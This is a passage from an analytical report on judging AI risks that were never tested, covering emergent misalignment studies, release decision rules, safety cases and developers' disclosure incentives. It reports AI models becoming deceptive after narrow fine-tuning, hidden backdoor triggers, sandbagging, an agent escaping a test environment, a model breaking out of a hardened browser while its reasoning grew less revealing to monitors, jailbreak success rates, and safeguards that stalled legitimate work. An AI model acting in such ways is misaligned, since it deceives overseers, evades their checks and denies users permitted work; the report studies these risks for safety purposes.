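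The original result was weaker than it looked, because Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. About 20% of the model's answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o, which got worse on all six of their benchmarks, most of all on deception.

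The researchers then trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They did this twice with different random seeds. Only two models became broadly misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in only one run, although the data and method were the same. The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. So a fault in one area sometimes spreads to others, but an evaluator who finds a fault can't assume it has spread.

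When a fault does spread, it affects some areas more than others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. They scored each change on a scale where 0 is no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible behaviour.

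They compared these scores with the usual measure, the share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. That rate correlated strongly (0.84) with the overall size of the change, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The insecure-code models averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, so a tester who asked only those questions would have missed a 0.18 rise in discrimination.

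Deception rose in every model, but only barely in one. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least, and no model's average rise exceeded 0.176. If that pattern holds more widely, a developer who sees a sign of bad training in area B should worry more about area E, where an agent might hide what it is doing, than about area C. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once and used language models to judge the answers, so the exact figures could change.

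*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven. The researchers found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Testers might eventually use such measurements to guess which untested areas a fault is most likely to affect.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that different types of harmful answers share a cause. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a tiny set of parameters that a model relies on when it gives one type of harmful answer. Disabling them also greatly reduced harmful answers of other types, and did little damage to most ordinary abilities. This separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities appeared mainly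 in models that had been through safety training, so a developer's training method seems to be part of the cause.

This is good evidence of a link between areas where a person asks for something harmful, such as A and C. It is weaker evidence about the model's knowledge, because the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. It also shows little about E, where an agent may cause harm that nobody asked for.

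### How risks vary between models

Another approach is to test models as released and see whether those that do well on one risk also do well on others. In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored 14 models on nine risk dimensions and concluded that safety advantages don't transfer from one dimension to another. No model ranked first outright on more than two dimensions, though GPT-4o tied for first on two more. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but tied for worst on manipulation. DeepSeek-R1 came first on sandbagging and last on two other benchmarks.

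Counting winners is a crude way to measure this. Even if all nine risks had a common cause, small differences between 14 closely matched models could put different models first on different risks. Correlations use more of the data, and across all 36 pairs of dimensions, the published scores have an average correlation of only about 0.06. In the invented example, faults in any two areas have a higher correlation, 0.14, and even that moved C by only about four points after two clean results.

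The three honesty benchmarks have an average correlation of about 0.35 with one another, compared with about 0.03 for the remaining pairs. These figures are rough because they come from only 14 models, and most models score above 90% on two of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, the figures suggest that a good result on one risk is some evidence of safety on closely related risks and almost none on distant ones.

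A shared cause can also raise one risk and lower another. On manipulation, where higher scores are safer, the models that Zhang and colleagues class as reasoning models averaged 11.6%, compared with around 30% for the others. But two of the reasoning models tied for first on one of the deception benchmarks. If the same training improves safety in one area and harms it in another, a good result in the first could be weak evidence of a problem in the second.

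General capability may also reduce some risks while increasing others. Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models tend to be safer on ordinary harmful content, perhaps because they better understand what a request is for. But a more capable model can also give more useful help once someone gets past its refusals. A reader who wants to extend a good result from a tested area to an untested one therefore needs to know whether the model was unable to do harm or behaved well, since the two may carry over differently.

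### When some tests can certify the rest

All the evidence so far concerns probabilities. A developer might hope for a set of tests that guarantees good behaviour on tasks outside the set. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), presented at ICML, shows when such a guarantee is possible for a tester who sees only how well the model's answers score.

Suppose the tester wants to estimate the model's average failure rate in each of m environments, to within a margin of ε. If the environments share no inputs, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to m/ε². Results from one environment don't reduce the testing needed in another, because the model's behaviour on one environment's inputs places no limits on its behaviour on another's. Estimating only the highest of the m failure rates doesn't help, since the tester doesn't know in advance which environment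 has it.

If the environments share inputs, one set of tests can do several jobs. The tester draws inputs from a single mixture. To estimate the failure rate in a given environment, the tester gives each result more weight if its input is more common there than in the mixture, and less weight if it is rarer. The number of tests this takes grows with

(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of error. V, the χ²-radius, measures how far the environments are from the best single mixture. For five identical environments, 1 + V is 1, and for five with nothing in common it is 5. If each of the five takes 80% of its inputs from a common pool and 20% from a pool of its own, 1 + V comes to about 1.6. The tester can then measure all five with roughly a third of the tests it would take to measure each one separately.

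Evaluators still have to test C, D and E, because the mixture has to include inputs from every environment. Tests in A and B would certify C only if everything people might ask in C could already come up in A or B. The theorem also assumes nothing about the model, so it makes no use of shared causes such as sound training. The guarantee is therefore reliable, but it implies very little about untested areas.

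Certifying that the model never fails is much harder. Suppose the possible inputs are all strings of 40 bits, about 1.1 trillion of them. One model never fails, and another fails only on a hidden block of 2,001 consecutive inputs. By the argument in Wu and colleagues' proof, a tester who runs 137 million tests has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. If no test hits it, both models pass every test, as with Srivastava's hidden triggers. A small circuit can produce such a block, so knowing that the model is small doesn't rule one out. But the tester can still say that failures are very rare, since 2,001 in 1.1 trillion is about two in a billion.

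Wu and colleagues also give an exception. A parity function computes whether an odd number of certain input bits are ones. If the tester knows that a model computes some parity function, but it's the wrong one, the model will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, and ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. Certification is easy here because a fault can't be confined to a small part of the input space. Emergent misalignment is a loose real-world counterpart, because when a fault spreads, tests in other areas have some chance of catching it.

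This kind of guarantee can easily fail if the tester is wrong about which models are possible. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many examples it takes to prove that a circuit computes the right function. Sometimes fairly few are enough, provided the circuit is known to have at most a certain number of gates. If it might have one more gate, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input. The researchers prove a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

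Researchers also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some passed extensive checks without error and then made mistakes on a larger test, often on different inputs from each other. This toy task and a set of worst-case proofs show that a guarantee about untested tasks has to rest on some knowledge of the model itself, which outputs alone don't provide. However, they don't show that real models have hidden faults like these.

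### Risks nobody has named

Areas C, D and E have at least been identified. Nobody can write a test for a harm that nobody has thought of, but a record of past failures gives some idea of how often new kinds of failure appear.

Suppose a developer has recorded 200 failures and sorted them by type, and 12 of the types have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new type:

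types seen once / all recorded failures = 12/200 = 6%

This works because a failure that is the only one of its type would have been a new type if it had come last. That is true of 12 of the 200 failures. If the next failure comes from the same process, it should have about a 12 in 200 chance of being a new type.

The 6% is the share of future failures expected to be of types missing from the present list, or about six of the next 100. It is not the probability that unknown types exist, which is close to 1 if new types are still turning up at this rate. The estimate doesn't measure how serious those failures will be. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts failures. If deleting a file and deleting a database count as different types, more types will have appeared only once, and the estimate will be higher.

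The more serious limit is that the estimate covers only failures that the same search could find. If all 200 failures came from single questions typed into a chat window, they could not include an agent breaking out of its test environment, however common that might be in use. If the estimate fell to zero after thousands more questions, this would show only that the developer had found nearly all the failures that single questions can reveal. No number of chat questions would have revealed the behaviour in AISI's July incident, for example.

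A developer can estimate how many types of failure its tests have missed by having two teams search separately, using different methods, and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 50 types and the other finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's types. If it also found 40% of all the types that exist, there are about 40/0.4 = 100 in total, and the two teams have missed 30 of them. The estimate of what they missed will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy failures, because that increases the overlap. It also leaves out any type that neither method can find.

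For harms that nobody has listed, results in the tested areas are evidence only through shared causes. If a failure in A makes it likely that the training was unsound, it is a reason to worry about unlisted harms as well as C, D and E. Clean results in A and B are a reason to worry slightly less. But the calculation for C started from a 20% chance of a fault, and we have no such estimate for a harm that nobody has imagined.

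## How untested risks are handled in a release decision

A developer with clean results in areas A and B and no tests of C, D and E still has to decide whether to release the model. It can make two mistakes. It can release a model that turns out to be unsafe, or it can hold back one that was safe all along. Let P be the probability that the model is unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when

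P × (cost of releasing an unsafe model) ≤ (1 − P) × (cost of needlessly delaying a safe one)

Rearranging this gives

P/(1 − P) ≤ 1/L

where L is the loss ratio, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. The left-hand side is the odds that the model is unsafe. So the developer should release the model only if those odds are at most 1 divided by the loss ratio, which is how Kaur derives the rule. If a needless delay would cost $1 billion and an unsafe release would do $100 billion of harm on average, L is 100, and the chance that the model is unsafe must be below about 1%.

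In an area with neither tests nor indirect evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the decision depends on the prior odds. In the invented model, the clean results in A and B were weak indirect evidence about C (nuclear and radiological weapons), which left a 15.8% chance of a serious fault there. That is odds of 0.19, about 19 times the limit. Release would make sense only if L were 5.3 or less, and most people would probably say that releasing a model that helps someone build a nuclear weapon is much more than five times as bad as a delay.

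Areas A and B passed their tests but still fail the rule, because under the same assumptions each has about a 4% chance of a fault that the testers missed. The limit should also apply to the whole model. If a fault in any of the five areas would be equally bad, the chance of a fault anywhere has to be below 1%, which allows only about 0.2% per area. The invented model has a 38% chance of a fault in at least one area.

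### Guessed odds and blocked releases

One objection is that these probabilities are made up. That is true in the example, and for a new kind of risk in a real model, nobody has a record of past cases to count, so one sensible expert might estimate 0.1% and another 20%.

If the loss ratio is 100, a developer that releases the model is acting as if the chance of a serious fault were below 1%, even if it never writes down an estimate. So it only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 1%, which is often easier than finding the exact figure. If informed estimates run from 3% to 40%, the rule is against release even though the experts disagree widely about the risk. If they run from 0.1% to 20%, the rule doesn't settle the decision, but a test of C would be worth running because the result could change it.

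A worse problem is that a developer that wants to release a model can always choose a guess that favors release, such as 0.5%. Kaur's reporting template therefore includes the prior odds and the loss ratio, so that readers can substitute their own. Developers are far from publishing such numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). One criterion was whether the company states how much risk it will accept as a severity multiplied by a probability, and all 12 scored 0%.

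The other objection is that every general-purpose model has untested areas, but the rule would not therefore block every release. It requires only low odds of a serious fault, not proof of safety. A weak model whose prior chance of a serious fault in C was well below 1% could pass without a test. A model that fails can be tested further. Two independent clean tests of C, each able to catch 80% of faults, would lower the 15.8% chance to 0.7%.

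The loss ratio isn't always 100. It depends on the average harm from an unsafe release, including cases where nobody ever exploits the fault. Delaying a release can also cause harm. OpenAI argues, for example, that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

The objection is right about areas where no practical test exists, such as harms too rare for any benchmark to detect. There the rule does block release, unless the developer finds other evidence or reduces the harm a fault could do. Some developers loosen the requirement by counting only the harm their model would add to what competitors' models already make possible. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows this. This reasonably measures the effects of a single release, but if every developer uses the others as its baseline, they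 can all become less careful.

A developer can leave an untested area out of its report, assume the model is dangerous there, argue from other evidence, restrict use to what it has tested, or release the model and monitor it. It can also combine several of these.

### Leaving the area out

The easiest course is to publish the results for risks A and B and say nothing about the rest. This is partly defensible, because nobody can list every untested harm, and a detailed list might show people new ways to cause harm. Even *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which calls for developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, makes an exception for anything that would alert malicious people to new threats.

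That exception can't cover risks as familiar as nuclear weapons or mass persuasion. When a report omits one of these, a reader can't tell whether the developer judged the risk low, had no way to test it, or forgot about it.

Stelling and colleagues scored how well companies explain leaving out certain risks. To get full marks, a company had to cover the main risks in the research literature or justify each exclusion strongly, for example with published research or the agreement of named outside experts. They also scored commitments to look for previously unknown risks before and after release.

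| Company | Justifies exclusions | Searches for unknown risks before release | Monitors for novel risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
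| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 25% |

On this scale, 10% means a company barely mentions the subject, and 50% means the company covers it moderately well, with important gaps. OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for including a risk (it must be plausible, measurable and severe, among other things), but neither explains why the risks it leaves out don't meet them.

Cohere says it excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because research on how likely they are is immature. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If the research is too immature to show anything, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the prior odds barely change, so excluding these risks is justified only if those odds were already low.

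The middle column is nearly empty because no company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk before release. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA earned their few points by suggesting that testing might reveal some. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may search for unknown risks even if it hasn't promised to. They also predate the current version of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, helped G42 write its framework.

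### Presuming danger until shown otherwise

A developer could instead treat the model as dangerous in C until it has evidence that the model is safe there. If wrongly trusting the model would cause 100 times as much loss as being needlessly cautious, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, not its critics.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety rules, which appear online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allow a developer to go ahead with a model only if the developer itself has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and the code endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

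OpenAI acted on such a presumption when it announced on August 7, 2026 that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's network and tool access, and set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training.

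Stronger evidence came over the next 25 days. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1. If the company had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have run a model with these abilities under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

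OpenAI had used the same approach at the lower High level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) states that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In June 2025, the company had begun to strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. The presumption turned out to be correct for Astra, but one case can't show how often it will be.

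The presumption about Astra also depended on test results. In an area without tests, a developer would have no worrying score to act on, so it would have to adopt the presumption in advance.

Under the decision rule, "cannot rule out" means that the odds of danger are still above 1/L. Taken literally, the phrase would be too strict a standard, since nobody can rule out any danger completely. A developer can also presume that a model is dangerous and still release it. OpenAI presumed that Astra had a dangerous ability, and released it once the company believed its safeguards were strong enough. That is harder to do in area C, because a developer that has never studied how a model might help with nuclear weapons won't know which safeguards would be enough.

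### Arguing from other evidence

A developer can sometimes learn about an untested ability by testing a simpler one. If a model can't do basic nuclear physics, it probably can't help much with designing a weapon. To bring C below the limit, failure on the simpler task must have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 or less. So if models without the dangerous ability always fail the simpler task, models with the ability must fail it no more than about one time in 20.

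This argument works only if the dangerous skill requires the simpler one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it fails if the model can reach the goal by an unexpected route. A model might be poor at physics, for instance, but very good at finding people who will sell restricted equipment. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption for human misuse, if evaluators understand the possible routes as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI acting on its own, which might find routes that no human would. The argument is therefore more promising for area C than for area E. It also no longer applies once the model passes the simpler task, as a strong model often will.

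A developer can also compare the model with a similar one that has already been assessed. The EU code recognises such arguments and calls the earlier model a safe reference model. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
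- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's inclinations or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI gives the example of a company that trains three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and it applies similar protections to Sonnet, it can use the Opus result to support the case that Sonnet is safe.

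The developer of a similar model doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is similar for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report updates otherwise due every six months. It still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and justify to the EU's AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

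Because the comparison applies to one risk at a time, a good result on biological weapons doesn't exempt a model from scrutiny on nuclear ones. One weakness in the code is that a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. So a developer could compare a new model with an old one that nobody ever tested in area C. Years of use without a known disaster provide some evidence about the old model's safety, but much less than a test would.

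The other weak point is that the required benchmarks cover only abilities. For inclinations, the developer just has to know of no important difference, so a developer that hasn't tested them can meet the requirement. However, the code also requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, which should make a careful developer hesitate to rely on that lack of evidence.

### Restricting use to what was tested

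A developer can also use restrictions to reduce the harm a fault could do, without changing the chance that there is one. To make a 15.8% chance of a fault acceptable, the restrictions would have to cut the loss ratio from 100 to about 5, which means preventing about 95% of the expected harm.

Whether this is possible depends on the area. Releasing the invented model only as a chatbot without tools removes most of the risk in area E, because the model can't take unauthorised actions without tools. But it does almost nothing to reduce the risk in area D, because a chatbot can still persuade people. The developer also can't easily limit a general-purpose model to tested subjects, because users can ask it about anything.

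The developer could add a filter that blocks questions about nuclear weapons. But then someone has to test the filter, and a developer with the expertise to do that could probably test the model too. Filters and refusals also have to withstand repeated attempts to get past them. When OpenAI tested attempts to get past Astra's refusals on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success each time, eight attempts would give them about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why OpenAI adds other layers, such as classifiers and stricter limits for high-risk accounts.

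OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later. The EU code lists staged access like this as an example of a safety measure. It is a sensible response to a danger that tests have found, but if a developer restricts only the abilities its tests have shown to be dangerous, everyone can still use the untested ones.

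Restrictions also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Releasing the model and monitoring it

Real use will reveal problems that no tester thought of, and monitoring is the only one of these approaches that can catch them. The EU code requires developers to monitor their models and suggests methods such as user reports, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

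How much monitoring helps depends on how the harm unfolds. Suppose a fault in area D would lead to 1,000 similar propaganda campaigns, and the developer notices and fixes it after 50. Monitoring has then prevented 95% of the harm, which is about what the rule requires. But if a fault in area C leads to a single nuclear attack, the developer finds out too late. Monitoring also helps much less if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

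Some monitoring can stop harm while it is happening. OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions, and these automatically halt work that looks unauthorised. This helps with area E, but it depends on the model's reasoning showing what the model is doing, and Astra's reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's.

A developer that relies on monitoring should say in advance what it will watch for and what would make it withdraw the model. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' frameworks and found that all but Meta's, G42's and Cohere's scored 10% or less on monitoring for novel risks. They also found that Google DeepMind's framework had become less specific. An earlier version listed the information that monitoring should draw on, such as misuse incidents and continued testing, but the next version referred only to "post-market monitoring".

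The best approach for the invented model probably differs by area. The developer should assume the model is dangerous in C and pay for tests, because the harm could be sudden and irreversible. It could release the model without tools while it tests E. In D, it might release the model to a limited number of users and monitor them, if it has good reason to think it would notice manipulation early.

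### What a safety case records

A developer that uses several of these approaches needs to show how they fit together. It can do this with a safety case, which uses evidence and stated assumptions to make a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, provide a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this claim into increasingly specific sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. Risk models, simplified tasks and capability tests already contain such arguments implicitly, and the template makes them explicit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument in which the developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. Both are illustrations, since Goemans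 and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept and the other paper doesn't claim that its sketch would be sufficient or sound.

The format makes some gaps easy to see. If the main claim is that the invented model can't give serious help with weapons, the sub-claim about nuclear weapons will have no evidence under it. But a gap won't show if nobody thought to include the sub-claim, so someone also has to argue that the list of threats is complete. That is the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list. The next two are that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities.

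It's worth seeing how much doubt about such assumptions matters. Suppose a clean result would put the chance of danger at 0.5% if all three assumptions hold, and that each independently has a 95% chance of holding. There is then a 14.3% chance that at least one fails. If one does, suppose that the result is worthless and the chance of danger goes back to 20%. Overall, the chance of danger is

0.857 × 0.5% + 0.143 × 20% ≈ 3.3%

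That is more than six times the figure the developer would report if it treated its assumptions as certain, which is enough to change the decision when the loss ratio is 100.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests, and development of high-risk systems should stop. They also think that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so their proposal could halt a great deal of work. The earlier objection about blocked releases has more force here, because they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability before development continues. A regulator could require developers to publish their assumptions without adopting the limits that follow when those assumptions can't be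 justified. It could also require developers to say how confident they are in each assumption, then include the remaining doubt in the odds as above.

A safety case should also say what would make it out of date. Under the EU code, a developer has to tell the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update its report. Astra's hacking skills, for example, would have invalidated an argument that the model couldn't carry out cyberattacks.

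### Wording the conclusion

Most readers will never see the safety case and will rely on a sentence or two in a system card or press release. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how much information such short summaries can leave out. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a single rating of "Medium" for persuasion, although the model's text had only just crossed the threshold from low to medium and its voice had been rated low. Samadi argues that a public claim should let readers see what the developer tested, what it compared the results with, which threshold it applied, whether safeguards were on, and what remains uncertain.

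For the invented model, a developer might be tempted to write:

> We evaluated the model extensively before release and found no serious risks.

This could be literally true, but most readers will take it to cover all five areas. A better version would be:

> We tested the release version of the model, with its safeguards on, for help with biological weapons and for cyberattacks. We found no serious faults. Our tests catch about 80% of such faults, and we estimate a 4% chance in each area that we missed one. We have not tested the model for help with nuclear or radiological weapons, for mass persuasion, or for unauthorised actions as an agent. We estimate a 16% chance of a serious fault in each of these areas, based largely on a guess about how often our training goes wrong. Our limit is 1% for the model as a whole, so we are not releasing it yet.

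To release the model anyway, the developer would have to change one of these numbers or explain why it is ignoring its own limit. Readers can then challenge that specific choice, which they can't do if the developer only claims "no serious risks".

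## How commercial incentives affect what is tested and how results are read

A developer that writes "no serious risks" about the invented model stands to gain more than one that admits it has a 1% limit and has missed it. A sceptic could build an argument on this:

1. The developer decides which tests to run.
2. The developer gains from releasing the model.
3. The developer can leave unfavourable results unreported.
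4. So the developer has partly selected the favourable results it publishes, and they are weaker evidence of safety than they look.

The argument's conclusion would follow even if every published number were accurate, so each premise is worth checking to see how far it is true.

Developers design most of the tests that support a model's release, though government institutes and outside evaluators run some of their own. The EU code also requires developers who follow it to identify and assess their models' risks.

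Premise 2 needs a qualification, because an unsafe release can ruin a developer, which gives it a good reason to look for faults, but it wouldn't bear all the harm. In the earlier example, where the loss ratio was 100, suppose the developer pays the whole $1 billion cost of a delay but would go bankrupt after paying for $5 billion of the $100 billion in damage. Its loss ratio is then 5, and on average it gains by releasing any model with less than a 1 in 6 (16.7%) chance of being unsafe. The 15.8% chance of a fault in area C (nuclear and radiological weapons) is far above society's limit of about 1% but, taken alone, just within the developer's. The developer and someone who counts all the damage could therefore honestly agree about the test results and still disagree about release.

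Premise 3 is true of most voluntary tests. Employees sometimes leak results and regulators can ask for them, but someone reading a system card can't tell whether a missing result is a failure the developer left out or a test nobody ran.

### One pass out of five

The effect of selection depends on how many results the developer can choose from. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test suite with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. If the developer names the suite in advance and publishes the result either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. A reader who began with even odds that the model is unsafe would then put the probability at 18%.

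Now suppose the developer has five such suites, with independent results, and may publish any one pass. An unsafe model fails all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5), so it usually has a pass to publish. A safe model almost always has one. The likelihood ratio of the published pass is

(1 − 0.8^5)/(1 − 0.1^5) ≈ 0.67

and the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%.

| Suites the developer can choose from | Likelihood ratio of one published pass | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
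|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 47% |

If the suites nearly always agree, the developer has less to choose from and the ratio stays closer to 0.22. A developer can also choose between scoring rules, numbers of attempts or versions of the model, and may not think of this as selection.

These ratios are for a reader who knows only that the developer could choose which results to publish. The full record might be far worse. If the model passed one suite and failed the other four, publishing everything would multiply the odds that it is unsafe by about 910, because a safe model would almost never fail that many. If it passed all five, publishing everything would divide those odds by about 1,800, so the developer would have a strong reason to do it. A reader who knows that the developer ran five suites, but sees only one pass,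 should therefore suspect that the other four went badly.

### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, separately worked out why readers should treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose each developer has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and may publish it or stay silent but can't lie. If everyone stayed silent, readers would assume each developer had the average score, 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would then publish. The silent ones would have scores of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only developers with the worst score have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers should take silence to mean a 1.

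If this worked perfectly, developers would reveal nearly everything without any law requiring it. But it works only if readers know that the developer has a score. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) found that when investors don't know whether managers have news, managers with bad news can stay silent because investors can't tell them from managers with no news.

How much a missing result should raise readers' estimate of risk depends heavily on how likely they think it is that the developer ran the test. Suppose that, before any test, area C has a 20% chance of a serious fault, that the test of C has the same pass rates as the suites above, and that the developer publishes passes and hides failures. If readers know that the developer ran the test, no published result means a failure, which multiplies the odds of a fault by 8 and raises the chance to 67%. If they think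 there was an even chance that the developer ran it, the missing result multiplies the odds by 1.6 and raises the chance to 29%. If they think there was only a one in ten chance that the developer ran it, the chance of a fault rises only to 21%.

A developer can protect itself from suspicion by not revealing which tests it runs. It can protect itself even better by not running a test it expects the model to fail, because a missing result is not evidence of a fault if the test never took place. This is a good reason to presume danger in untested areas, since a developer would otherwise benefit from not knowing about its model's faults.

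Readers may also fail to infer bad news from silence when they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) is a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it truthfully. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. The guessers always knew that the first player had a number, so Dye's problem didn't arise. Players who saw low numbers often kept quiet, and many guessers weren't sceptical enough about their silence. Guessers did better with repeated feedback on the true numbers.

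Readers of system cards rarely learn what an omitted test would have shown. Someone reading hundreds of pages about a model also has a much harder problem than students playing a laboratory game. Developers could remedy this by publishing a list of planned tests before they have any results. Readers would then know which results to expect, and a missing one would count against the developer.

### Effort moves to what people can see

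Incentives can affect which tests a developer runs, even if it publishes every result. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder for the worker, so a reward for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to weaken the reward or pay a fixed wage. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time on what the test leaves out.

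Suppose the invented developer has ten safety researchers, two for each of areas A to E, but customers and journalists see results only for A and B. Moving the other six researchers to A and B would improve every published number and leave nobody working on C, D and E. The developer might do this even if its managers care about safety, because work on A and B produces results they can show to customers and journalists.

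The model's conclusion reverses when effort on one task makes another easier. The other areas also benefit if the developer improves its results in A and B by making its training sounder in general, but not if it trains the AI only on the kinds of question those tests contain. The evidence on shared causes suggests developers can do either.

Anthropic uses AI research to represent every field that AI might speed up, on the grounds that it understands this field best. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that AI research is probably an early warning for the other fields, but that Anthropic should have argued for this explicitly, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It is hard to tell whether familiarity is a good reason or just a convenient one, because a developer will usually understand the areas it has already tested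 better than those it hasn't, and could use that to justify never testing anything new.

### Scores without a pass mark

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, covers reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He complains about the missing explanations mentioned earlier, and also that the companies mostly didn't say what score would have changed their conclusions.

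OpenAI, for example, said that its models lacked dangerous hacking skills because they didn't solve enough professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a prepared system. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been enough. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why it thought o3 hadn't yet reached that point.

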